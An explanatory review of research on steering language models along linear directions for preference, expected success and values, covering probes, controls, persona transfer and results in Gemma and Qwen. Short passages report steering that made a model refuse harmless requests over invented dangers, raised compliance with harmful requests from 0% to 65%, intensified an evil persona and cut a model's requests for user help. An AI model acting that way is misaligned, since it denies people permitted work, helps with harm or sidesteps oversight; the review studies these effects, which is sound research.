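# How far linear steering of value-laden concepts generalises across contexts and models

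## What it means to steer a concept, and what it means for steering to generalise

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering the numbers the model computes as it runs. A researcher finds a vector that seems to correspond to a concept, such as refusal, and adds it to the model's internal state as the model produces text. If the vector does correspond to refusal, adding it makes the model refuse more often, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less often.

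The same technique can target value-laden concepts: what the model prefers, whether its task is going well, what is pleasant or harmful, and human values such as benevolence. A vector that reliably shifted one of these concepts would give some control over the model's goals. The amount of control depends on whether the vector still works on prompts and models other than the ones it was derived from.

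### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a stack of layers updates these lists in turn, and the model uses the final list to compute probabilities for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial list and the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is the state of the stream at one token after one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers.

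Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 14 stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it. However, the stream's individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two separately trained models therefore have no coordinates in common, and a vector copied from one into the other would point in an arbitrary direction.

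### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) traces the idea to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". If the hypothesis holds, a weighted sum of an activation's numbers shows whether a concept is present, and adding a vector to the activation changes that concept without changing others.

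Leaving other concepts unchanged is a strict requirement. A vector for the change from male to female should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French more likely relative to English. Park and colleagues prove that a vector meeting their formal definition has this property, but they define concepts through pairs of single words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that many concepts have no such pair. For example, the falsehood of "The earth is flat" does not lie in any single word. Whether a task is going well also cannot be captured by a pair of words. For such concepts, researchers usually compare activations on whole contrasting texts.

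### Three formulas and a worked example

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Take the average activation on texts that show the concept, μ₊, and the average on texts that do not, μ₋, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a label or a score from an activation h. It learns a weight vector w and a constant b:

s = w·h + b

For a graded quantity, such as how much a model favours a task, s is the prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic probe converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and training picks the w and b that best predict the labels. The direction of w is the candidate direction for the concept.

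Additive steering replaces the activation with

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength and the sign. The raw value of α means little by itself, since the typical length of an activation differs between layers and between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer. Even equal fractions need not disturb two models equally.

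Suppose activations had only two numbers. Positive examples average (3, 2) and negative examples average (1, 1), so the difference is v = (2, 1). Dividing v by its length, √5, gives the unit vector u ≈ (0.89, 0.45). A new activation, (2, 0), has a score of about 1.79 on u, which is closer to the negative mean's score of 1.34 than to the positive mean's 3.58. Adding two units of u raises the new activation's score to 3.79, above that of the positive mean.

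Steering along a direction raises the score on that direction by construction, because (h + αu)·u = h·u + α for any unit vector u. A random direction would show the same rise. Checking the score a few layers later helps little, because the added vector is usually still in the residual stream. Only a change in behaviour, such as a different choice, answer or piece of text, counts as evidence that steering worked.

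### Reading and steering can favour different directions

The toy example used one vector as both probe and steering vector, but a small change to the example makes the two differ. Suppose that within each class, the first number has four times the variance of the second. The first number is then a noisy indicator of the class, so the best probe gives more weight to the second and points along (0.5, 1), about 37 degrees away from v. The step from the average negative example to the average positive one is still (2, 1).

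In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) looked for this gap in three models from different families. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe in each model scored a true answer higher than a false one at least 96% of the time, yet it steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. Some directions between the two steered better, but that advantage shrank or vanished when they used the same texts for probing and steering.

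Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a steering vector and a probe are different kinds of object. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number. Doubling the first coordinate of the toy space turns the steering vector (2, 1) into (4, 1), but a probe with weights (2, 1) must become (1, 1) to give the same scores. On their account, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

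A probe can also pick up information that the model does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the activations of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into finer features and removed some of them. Removing features that a truth probe shared with the model's computation flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. For this reason, *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats readout combined with steering as a strictly stronger test than either alone.

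### Evaluative and descriptive properties

A model may represent an ice cream as cold or as good. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, use this example to distinguish descriptive properties, which belong to the object, from evaluative ones, which concern how favourable the object is to the model in its current context. They set three conditions for an evaluative direction: it must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, its response to a given task must change when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and steering along it must change what the model chooses. The second condition does the most to rule out a merely descriptive direction, because the object stays the same while the model's evaluation of it changes.

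Several evaluative concepts are easy to run together:

- **Preference** is what the model picks when it has alternatives.
- **Goal-conduciveness** is whether events help or hinder the current goal, whatever that goal is worth.
- **Valence** is how positive or negative a state or a thing is. The word implies nothing about whether a model feels anything.
- **Harm** is damage to someone.
- **Named human values** are broad aims such as benevolence, which people hold to different degrees.

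A request for a eulogy shows how these concepts differ. The subject is sad, so its valence is low, but a model may still choose the eulogy over a spreadsheet task. The draft may also be going well, nobody comes to harm, and the finished text may express benevolence.

Harm and human values are awkward cases because a model can represent a request's danger simply as a fact about the text, like the fact that it is in French. A direction that separates dangerous requests from safe ones is evaluative only if it also tracks the model's current evaluation of the dangerous ones as bad, and a model playing a villain may rate them as better than the safe ones.

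### Kinds of generalisation

"The vector generalises" can mean many things, depending on what changed between finding the vector and testing it. In each case, either readout or steering may transfer without the other.

| What is new | Readout transfers if | Steering transfers if |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | the probe is right about unseen texts of the same kind | the vector shifts behaviour on unseen texts of the same kind |
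| Prompts | it stays right under new wording, topics or answer formats | the shift survives the new wording, topics or formats |
| Personas | it predicts what the new character prefers | the vector moves the new character's choices |
| Conversations | it stays right over many turns of dialogue | the vector changes free-running dialogue as intended |
| Training stage | a probe from the base model, which has had pretraining only, works after further training, or the reverse | a vector from one stage changes behaviour at the other |
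| Model family or size | a probe carried into another model predicts correctly there | a vector carried into another model changes behaviour there |

In the persona row, evaluative concepts differ from others because the correct ranking can change with the persona. If the default assistant favours harmless tasks and a villain favours harmful ones, a probe that still scores harmless tasks higher under the villain persona has failed to transfer, even though its ranking is stable.

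Success on one row is weak evidence of success on the next. Raj chose steering settings on multiple-choice questions in four models, and they worked almost exactly as well on unseen questions of the same type. The results were less consistent in free text, where a judge scored responses from 0 to 4. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the average score was 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 under positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

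Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, give two reasons why a direction fails in a new context. The direction may reflect something that was only correlated with the concept in the original data, or the model may encode the concept differently in the two contexts. More varied data can help with the first problem. In the second case, as with concepts that models encode along a curve, no single straight direction will work in every context.

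One of their experiments shows that a direction can still steer a model when its readout fails. In the training data for a harmful-request direction, most harmful requests were disguised, as role-play or otherwise, and most harmless ones were plain. In Gemma-2B, the difference in means classified 94.7% of test prompts correctly when that pattern held and 44.0% when the researchers reversed it. After the reversal, steering along the same vector still made the opposite response (refusing instead of complying, or complying instead of refusing) far more likely than the original one, though by a smaller margin than before.

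In repeated extraction, researchers apply the same method to each model separately and get a new vector each time. Raj did this and found that the best layers for steering were roughly 35–52% of the way through three of the models but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Successful steering with these vectors shows that the method works across models, but it doesn't establish whether the vectors correspond to one another.

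Steering one model with a vector mapped from another is a stronger test. Researchers run the same neutral texts through models A and B, fit a linear map M that predicts B's activations from A's, and steer B with Mv, where v is A's steering vector. Probes transform differently from steering vectors, so mapping a probe from A to B requires the transpose of a map fitted from B to A. Sadeghi and Becker mapped both probes and steering vectors between their three models. The mapped probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe, and the mapped steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of its own vector. Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones.

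### Controls

Any large enough push disturbs a model and may change its answers for reasons unrelated to the concept. The usual control is a random direction of equal norm (length). Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text raised abstentions by 7, 9 and 1 points, so some of the apparent effect did not depend on the concept.

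*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains that beating random directions is a low bar. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the comparison shows only that the chosen vector has more effect than an arbitrary one. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts, because it is more sensitive to some directions than to others. One stricter control matches the amount of disturbance to the model on unrelated text, and another rebuilds the vector from the same examples after flipping the labels of randomly chosen pairs. Raj ran all three controls, including random directions, and found that the average gain in the probability of the target answer was near zero for the controls and 0.124 for the real vectors.

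Label-flipping has a weakness too, because some flipped vectors remain similar to the real one. In Luo and colleagues' test on Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). Four of the 320 outperformed the real vector, and all four were close to it. When a real vector fails this comparison, the flipped vectors that outperform it may therefore be nearly the same vector.

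Probes need a different control because they can predict a model's preferences from the content of the text alone. If a model favours maths tasks, a probe that detects maths will predict this preference without detecting how the model evaluates them. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a separate text-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector summarising its content. This text-only baseline has no access to the internals of the model under study, so if it predicts just as well, the original probe's accuracy is no evidence of anything beyond the text. For a fair comparison, the baseline has to receive the whole conversation, including any persona instructions.

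The answer format can also make a steering result misleading. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors to move judgements of conduct between "taboo", "normal" and "expected", using questions where A, B and C stood for those labels in that order. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Under all five new assignments, the vectors pushed more towards the old letter than towards the intended judgement, and under two of them they pushed slightly away from that judgement. On another dataset of moral judgements, the vectors pushed more towards the intended judgement than towards the old letter. A study that used only one answer format could not have distinguished these cases.

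## Directions learned from a model's own choices

To find a direction for preference, researchers need to know how much a model favours each of many options, and the most direct source is the model's own choices. They usually fit a score for each option to those choices, then train a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations.

### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because some models favour one letter when they have no clear preference.

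They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5, a gap of 1 between the means gives x an 84% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 98%. A good fit means that a single ranking explains most of the choices. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

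On close pairs of outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as the models' way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also help if the habit were simply a bias towards a letter, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

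Mazeika and colleagues found that, in larger models, linear probes on the activations predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They did not steer with these probes, and instead retrained models to change their preferences.

Utilities that predict a model's choices may have little influence on its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt instead urged the model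 to do its best, its work won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. A direction learned from choices might therefore control what a model picks without affecting how hard it works.

### The preference vector

Gilg and colleagues studied choices between tasks instead of world states. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had each model choose one and complete it. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included real user queries, competition maths and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility μ for each task from the choices.

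Next, they ran each task through the model by itself and recorded one activation. In Gemma, they took it at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, and in Qwen at the last token before the reply. They then fitted a ridge probe, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It picks the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ (μᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where hᵢ is the activation for task i and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the regression could match the training data perfectly and learn little, because a Gemma activation has 5,376 numbers and there were only 4,000 training tasks. Another 1,000 tasks served to choose λ, and the last 1,000 were for testing. The fitted w is the preference vector.

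On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Their text-only baseline did worse on both models, and the gap was wider on unseen topics. An earlier forum report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a weaker text-embedding model as its baseline, which reached 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for the Gemma probe. A probe on the base version of Gemma reached 0.63, so some of the signal exists before post-training.

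The direction depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. Leaving out the harmful requests rotated Gemma's vector by about 16 degrees, while leaving out a collection of everyday instructions rotated it by about 45.

The probe also separated true statements from false ones, though its training data contained only tasks. The average scores of the two groups differed by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. The text-only baseline separated the statements about as well, so the result is weak evidence that the direction is evaluative and that the models represent truth as good.

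### When the model's preferences change

A better test keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese". For each cheese-related task, they measured how much the instruction changed the task's probe score and how often the model chose the task. The two changes correlated at about 0.95.

A probe that only matched the task to the stated liking could also do well here. The researchers therefore tried prompts with preferences that conflict on the task, such as a love of maths and a distaste for cheese, followed by a maths problem about cheese. The prompt does not determine how the model will weigh the two preferences, but the correlation was still 0.88.

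Gilg and colleagues tested how the probe's scores changed under an "evil" persona, a character named Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and wrote a reply that fulfilled each one. They then recorded the probe's score at the end of each reply. On average, harmful items scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The text-only baseline received the same conversations, and its difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 without changing sign. The baseline could respond to instructions, since its ranking of true and false statements reversed when the prompt ordered the model to lie.

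However, the gap between harmful and harmless items reversed cleanly only in Gemma, at the end of the model's reply. The gap narrowed but did not reverse at the end of the user's message in Gemma, or at either position in Qwen. The strongest evidence that the readout follows the persona's evaluation, beyond what the text alone would predict, therefore comes from one token position in one model.

### How well the readout transfers between personas

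Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities again under six persona prompts: the evil character, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, who believes she has subjective experience. A probe trained on the assistant might predict another persona's utilities only because the two like similar things, so the researchers compared each probe's accuracy with the correlation between the two sets of utilities. The probes beat this baseline in all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona.

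In some cases, a probe beats the baseline but still predicts weakly. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, and the assistant's probe predicted them at +0.24, which has the right sign but accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Across pairs of non-assistant personas, predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the utilities of the test persona and at 0.67 with those of the training persona, so they still reflect much of the training persona's preferences. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71.

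The result for the evil persona is also fragile. The earlier forum report tested the same character with a different set of tasks and a probe from a neighbouring layer and token, and got −0.16. A probe trained on a milder villain reached 0.68 on that character.

Probes barely transferred between the assistant and a sadistic character when the researchers trained that character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. The assistant's probe scored 0.94 at predicting the assistant's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored 0.71 at predicting the sadist's. When applied to the other character's activations, the assistant's probe scored −0.10 and the sadist's scored 0.05.

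One explanation is that fine-tuning gives a character its own representation of preference, whereas a prompted character reuses the assistant's. But the assistant's probe beat the baseline for eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned into Llama-3.1-8B, including one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. That comparison slightly favours the probe, because it uses the best layer for each character. The sadist test also used a larger model than the persona-prompt tests, which ran on Gemma, so the difference in results could come from the fine-tuning, the larger model or the extreme character.

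### Steering choices in Gemma

Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in a prompt and steered Gemma's choice between them by adding the preference vector to the activations over one task's text and subtracting it over the other's, at layer 23 of 62. With a vector of 6% of the average activation norm, Gemma chose a task about 99% of the time when they added the vector to that task and subtracted it from the alternative, and about 1% of the time when they swapped the signs. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and random directions of the same length had no effect. They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the 1% and 99% figures may slightly overstate the effect.

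The assistant's vector also steered the six other personas. On average, the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% to 95%, and the smallest swing for any persona was 81 percentage points. So steering transferred to the evil persona far better than readout did.

Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one made the assistant reliably avoid it, but adding the vector barely helped. If the choice depended only on the gap between the two tasks' scores, raising one score should work as well as lowering it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the assistant already values most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise their value. Two other results fit this explanation. When the pair included a harmful task, adding and subtracting the vector had nearly equal effects. Under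 the evil persona, which dislikes harmless tasks, adding the vector to one of two harmless tasks raised the chance of choosing it above 70%.

### Why the same push makes an evil persona more evil

Gilg and colleagues also added the vector throughout open-ended conversations. Under the evil persona, adding it at 3% of the activation norm raised a judge's rating of how evil the replies were from 3.14 to 4.9 on questions about the character. Under the assistant persona, the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every strength. If the vector represented evil itself, it should have changed the ratings under both personas.

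On their account, the vector increases whatever the current character treats as good, which for Damien Kross is cruelty. The same steering would then have different moral effects depending on the character, which matters for anyone hoping to set a model's goals this way.

A simpler explanation for some of the effect is that the vector may have weakened refusal, allowing the model to follow the persona prompt. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model declined to play the evil character and praised empathy, while the steered model played the character. The vector clearly affects refusal in the default assistant, where a 5% push raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and a push in the opposite direction made the model refuse some harmless requests over invented dangers. But weaker refusal can't explain the whole effect, because under a strong positive push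 the assistant turned down some tasks as beneath it.

The choice experiments are evidence against another explanation for why the vector makes an evil character more evil, which is that it makes the model comply more with its persona prompt. When Gilg and colleagues gave the evil persona one harmful and one harmless task and steered towards the harmless one, the model chose it, against its instructions. If the vector increased compliance, the model should have chosen the harmful task whichever one they steered towards. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message also made little difference. The chance of choosing the steered task ranged from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% when the prompt and tasks shared a message. The vector also steers the default assistant, which has no persona prompt.

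Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might make a task more salient, so that the model picks whatever stands out. The cheese experiment makes this less likely for the readout, because "you hate cheese" draws as much attention to cheese as "you adore cheese" does, but the scores move in opposite directions. It is weaker evidence about steering, where extra salience could still explain some of the effect.

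### The failure on Qwen, and how much the method matters

On Qwen-3.5-122B, the direction found by the same procedure predicted preferences more accurately than on Gemma, but steering with it barely changed the model's choices. Across the six layers that Gilg and colleagues tried, the largest swing in choice was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Much stronger steering at one layer, up to twice the activation norm, produced swings of only 0.05 to 0.17.

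The project's earlier attempt on Gemma offers a useful comparison, because it also found only a weak effect.

| Test | Model | Layer | Push, as share of activation norm | Task pairs | Change in chance of choosing the steered task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum report | Gemma-3-27B | 31 of 62 | ±3% | 300 close pairs | about 0.17 |
| Gilg and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 23 of 62 | ±6% | 150 | about 0.98 |
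| Gilg and colleagues, pilot | Qwen-3.5-122B | six of 48 | ±5% | 10 | −0.05 to 0.06 |

The forum report used pairs between which Gemma showed no firm preference, which should have been the easiest to shift. Its steering strength was lower than in the later experiments, but the choice of layer probably matters more. In those later experiments, steering worked mainly at layers 17–26 and peaked at layer 23, although the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32.

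Another experiment suggests why. Gilg and colleagues ran the same two tasks in both orders and copied the end-of-turn activation from one run into the other. Copying it at any layer from 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices, while copying it before layer 25 reversed almost none. Gemma's choice seems to be encoded at the end-of-turn token by layer 28, so steering on the text of the tasks at layer 31 comes largely too late to change it.

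This makes the Qwen result less conclusive. The Qwen pilot tested layers 25% and 50% of the way through the model but none in between, so it skipped the range where Gemma responds best, about 27–42%. Layers at the same relative depth may not have the same function in both models, however. The pilot also tried the very large pushes only at 79% and used only ten pairs of tasks.

Gilg and colleagues point to Qwen's architecture as a possible cause. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and steering with a single direction tends to have weaker effects on large models of this kind. The architecture does not prevent steering altogether. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a smaller mixture-of-experts model from the same Qwen 3.5 family with vectors that also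 came from probes. A vector for autonomy cut the model's requests for user help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Acting without asking differs from preferring one task to another, so the result doesn't show that a preference vector would work in that model.

The probe itself might also be part of the problem. Yap's probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were about equally accurate, but only the tool-use vector increased its target behaviour. In 2023, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* reported something similar for Llama-2-7b-chat, using people's judgements of which event was more pleasant rather than the model's own choices. Logistic regression classified the pairs best, at about 83%, but in later layers it steered worse than the difference in means. Both results fit the gap between probing and steering that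 Sadeghi and Becker found in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Gilg and colleagues steered Qwen with the probe's weights, so an obvious next test is to steer it with the difference in means between high-utility and low-utility tasks. However, the probe's weights worked almost perfectly on Gemma, so the type of vector is unlikely to be the only problem.

### More than one direction predicts preference

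Other directions in Gemma besides the preference vector also carry information about preferences. Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Each new probe was perpendicular to the earlier ones and predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics. On unseen topics, accuracy fell sharply after the first removal, so the later probes had mostly learned facts about particular topics. Across personas, though, the second direction did nearly as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

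Gemma can also choose without the preference vector. When the researchers removed that direction from every token as the model ran, 98–99% of its choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation behind a choice is spread over many directions, so removing this one has little effect. Adding the vector can thus override choices that don't ordinarily depend on it.

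### Gambles and bargains

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) learned directions from narrower choices in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They had Llama-3.3-70B choose between a sure 50 tokens of play money and an even chance of a larger or smaller prize. In a second game, the model accepted or rejected another player's offer to split 100 tokens. A probe trained on these choices classified 82% of held-out trials correctly, and the researchers report that adding its direction shifted the model's behaviour controllably.

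It's less clear that the probe detects an attitude to risk. Without steering, the model switched to the gamble once the prize reached about 125 tokens, so a probe that registered only the size of the prize would predict many of the choices. Steering along such a direction might make the prize seem larger without changing the model's attitude to risk. Gilg and colleagues' tests with changed preferences address this kind of problem.

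Learning from choices may still be better than learning from contrasting texts. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches on risky decisions, judgements of how risky something is, and free text about risky events. In all three, vectors fitted to the model's own measured attitude to risk steered it better than vectors from contrasting prompts.

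## Directions learned from success and failure at a task

A model can compare two tasks before it starts either of them. Once it is working on one, a different evaluation becomes useful: whether its current approach is likely to succeed. The idea has a standard form in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions and penalising others. The value of a state s is the total reward that the system can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

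V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the discount. Value in this sense differs from preference. A chess player who is about to win is in a high-value position even if she would rather be playing cards.

### Building the value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction for expected success in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They needed texts in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 guessing games. In each game, a user gives the player a series of paragraphs to rewrite to meet a secret criterion, such as including a dash or naming a gemstone. The user replies to each attempt with only +1 or −1, and the player gets up to five attempts per paragraph.

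Claude wrote the player's turns in imitation of Qwen, because games that a model actually played were too noisy. This let the researchers choose when the player discovers the criterion. The player guesses wrongly until a randomly chosen paragraph between the second and sixth, and from then on gets every paragraph right on the first attempt.

The value axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. If the criterion is a dash, the player might write "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Qwen reads the text, and the researchers subtract its average activation on the words before the dash from its average activation on the words after it. They then average this difference over all N games:

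v = (1/N) Σ (mean activation after − mean activation before)

To score a new text, they take the cosine between v and the activation at each token, and average the results.

In games with 25 new criteria, the axis separated tokens after the criterion was met from tokens before it, with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

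That result alone doesn't show that the axis represents expected success. In both the old and new games, words after the dash always come later in the paragraph than words before it, so a direction for position in the text could also do well. The player has also stated the criterion before it starts writing, so its prospects are good on both sides of the dash, and the contrast may be closer to "criterion met" than to "likely to succeed". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an axis built from one synthetic domain may include quirks of that domain, and the case for a broader interpretation depends on their tests in other domains.

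### Mathematics and code

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then asked it whether its answer was correct. The word "yes" scored higher on the axis than "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the axis does not simply detect agreement. Scores on the last few tokens before the reply also separated the problems on which Qwen usually said "yes", whether or not its answer was right, from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.

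Solutions containing a phrase that signals a change of course, such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", also had lower average scores on the axis than solutions without one. The score dropped sharply just before the phrase appeared.

For code, the researchers damaged correct solutions to 225 programming problems in four ways. On average, the correct versions scored higher on the axis than each kind of damaged version. The gap was 1.05 standard deviations for shuffled lines and 0.69 for variable names shortened to single letters, but smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors. Short variable names make a program harder to read without stopping it from working, so the axis seems to respond partly to how orderly the code looks. An accurate estimate of success should fall more for a real bug than for short names, although Qwen may have missed some of the bugs.

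### Steering confidence

Adding the axis at layer 21 made Qwen more likely to predict that a half-finished AIME solution would reach the right answer, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. When the question was inverted, adding the axis reduced the number of "yes" answers. Adding it also reduced the share of solutions with backtracking, while subtracting it increased that share. On programming tasks, adding the axis produced shorter solutions with fewer comments and type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds), and subtracting it produced long comments that read like thinking aloud.

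Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which a general disturbance to the model would not explain. The researchers repeated the tests at later layers, with steering strengths up to 50% of the average activation norm, and the effects had the expected signs at several of those layers.

The axis might still represent something narrower, such as the confidence a model is about to express. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes directions built from high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and adding them at a token next to the answer changed the model's stated confidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such representations may be one component of a more general value direction. Their programming results favour this broader interpretation, because nobody asked Qwen how confident it was in the code, although the reduction in comments could also be a change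 of style.

### Expected success is not desirability

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether training a model to prefer something raises its score on the axis. They trained 50 copies of Qwen by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Each copy learned to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. After training, the copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

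The researchers placed each option in turn in the model's reply and measured its score on the value axis. The preferred word scored highest in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% (about chance) before training. So the training affected the scores, but much less than it affected the choices.

The preference also affected unrelated programming tasks. When asked to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the trained copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints. Other words had little effect, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. Steering along the axis produces the same changes.

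Jiang and colleagues report in a footnote that they also steered Qwen, as it was before the word training, along the axis on the tokens of one option in the user's message. This did not make Qwen pick that option more often. It picked the option about 38% of the time with almost no steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. This is evidence against the idea that the axis represents how desirable an option is, which the other results might suggest.

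Readout shows the same split between the model's own reply and the user's message. In ten of the trained copies, the share of trials in which the preferred word ranked highest rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the model's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's message. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course, which the model does not have while it is still reading a list of options.

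The same games also yielded a direction that does affect choice. Jiang and colleagues took the average activation over the whole paragraph that follows the first +1 and subtracted the average over the paragraph before it, where the player discovers the criterion. They call the result the boundary axis. After the word training, the preferred word ranked higher on this axis in both the user's message and the reply. Steering an option along the axis raised its chance of being chosen from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the axis represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn approval. A small change in method therefore produced a direction that looks more like preference than confidence.

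The null steering result may be due to the researchers steering too late in the model. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and they used layer 19 for the boundary axis and layer 21 for the value axis, both past the halfway point. In Gemma, steering with the preference vector changed choices mainly when applied before the halfway point, and steering only one of the two options roughly halved the effect. The readout result does not depend on where the researchers steered, so it is stronger evidence that the value axis is not a preference vector.

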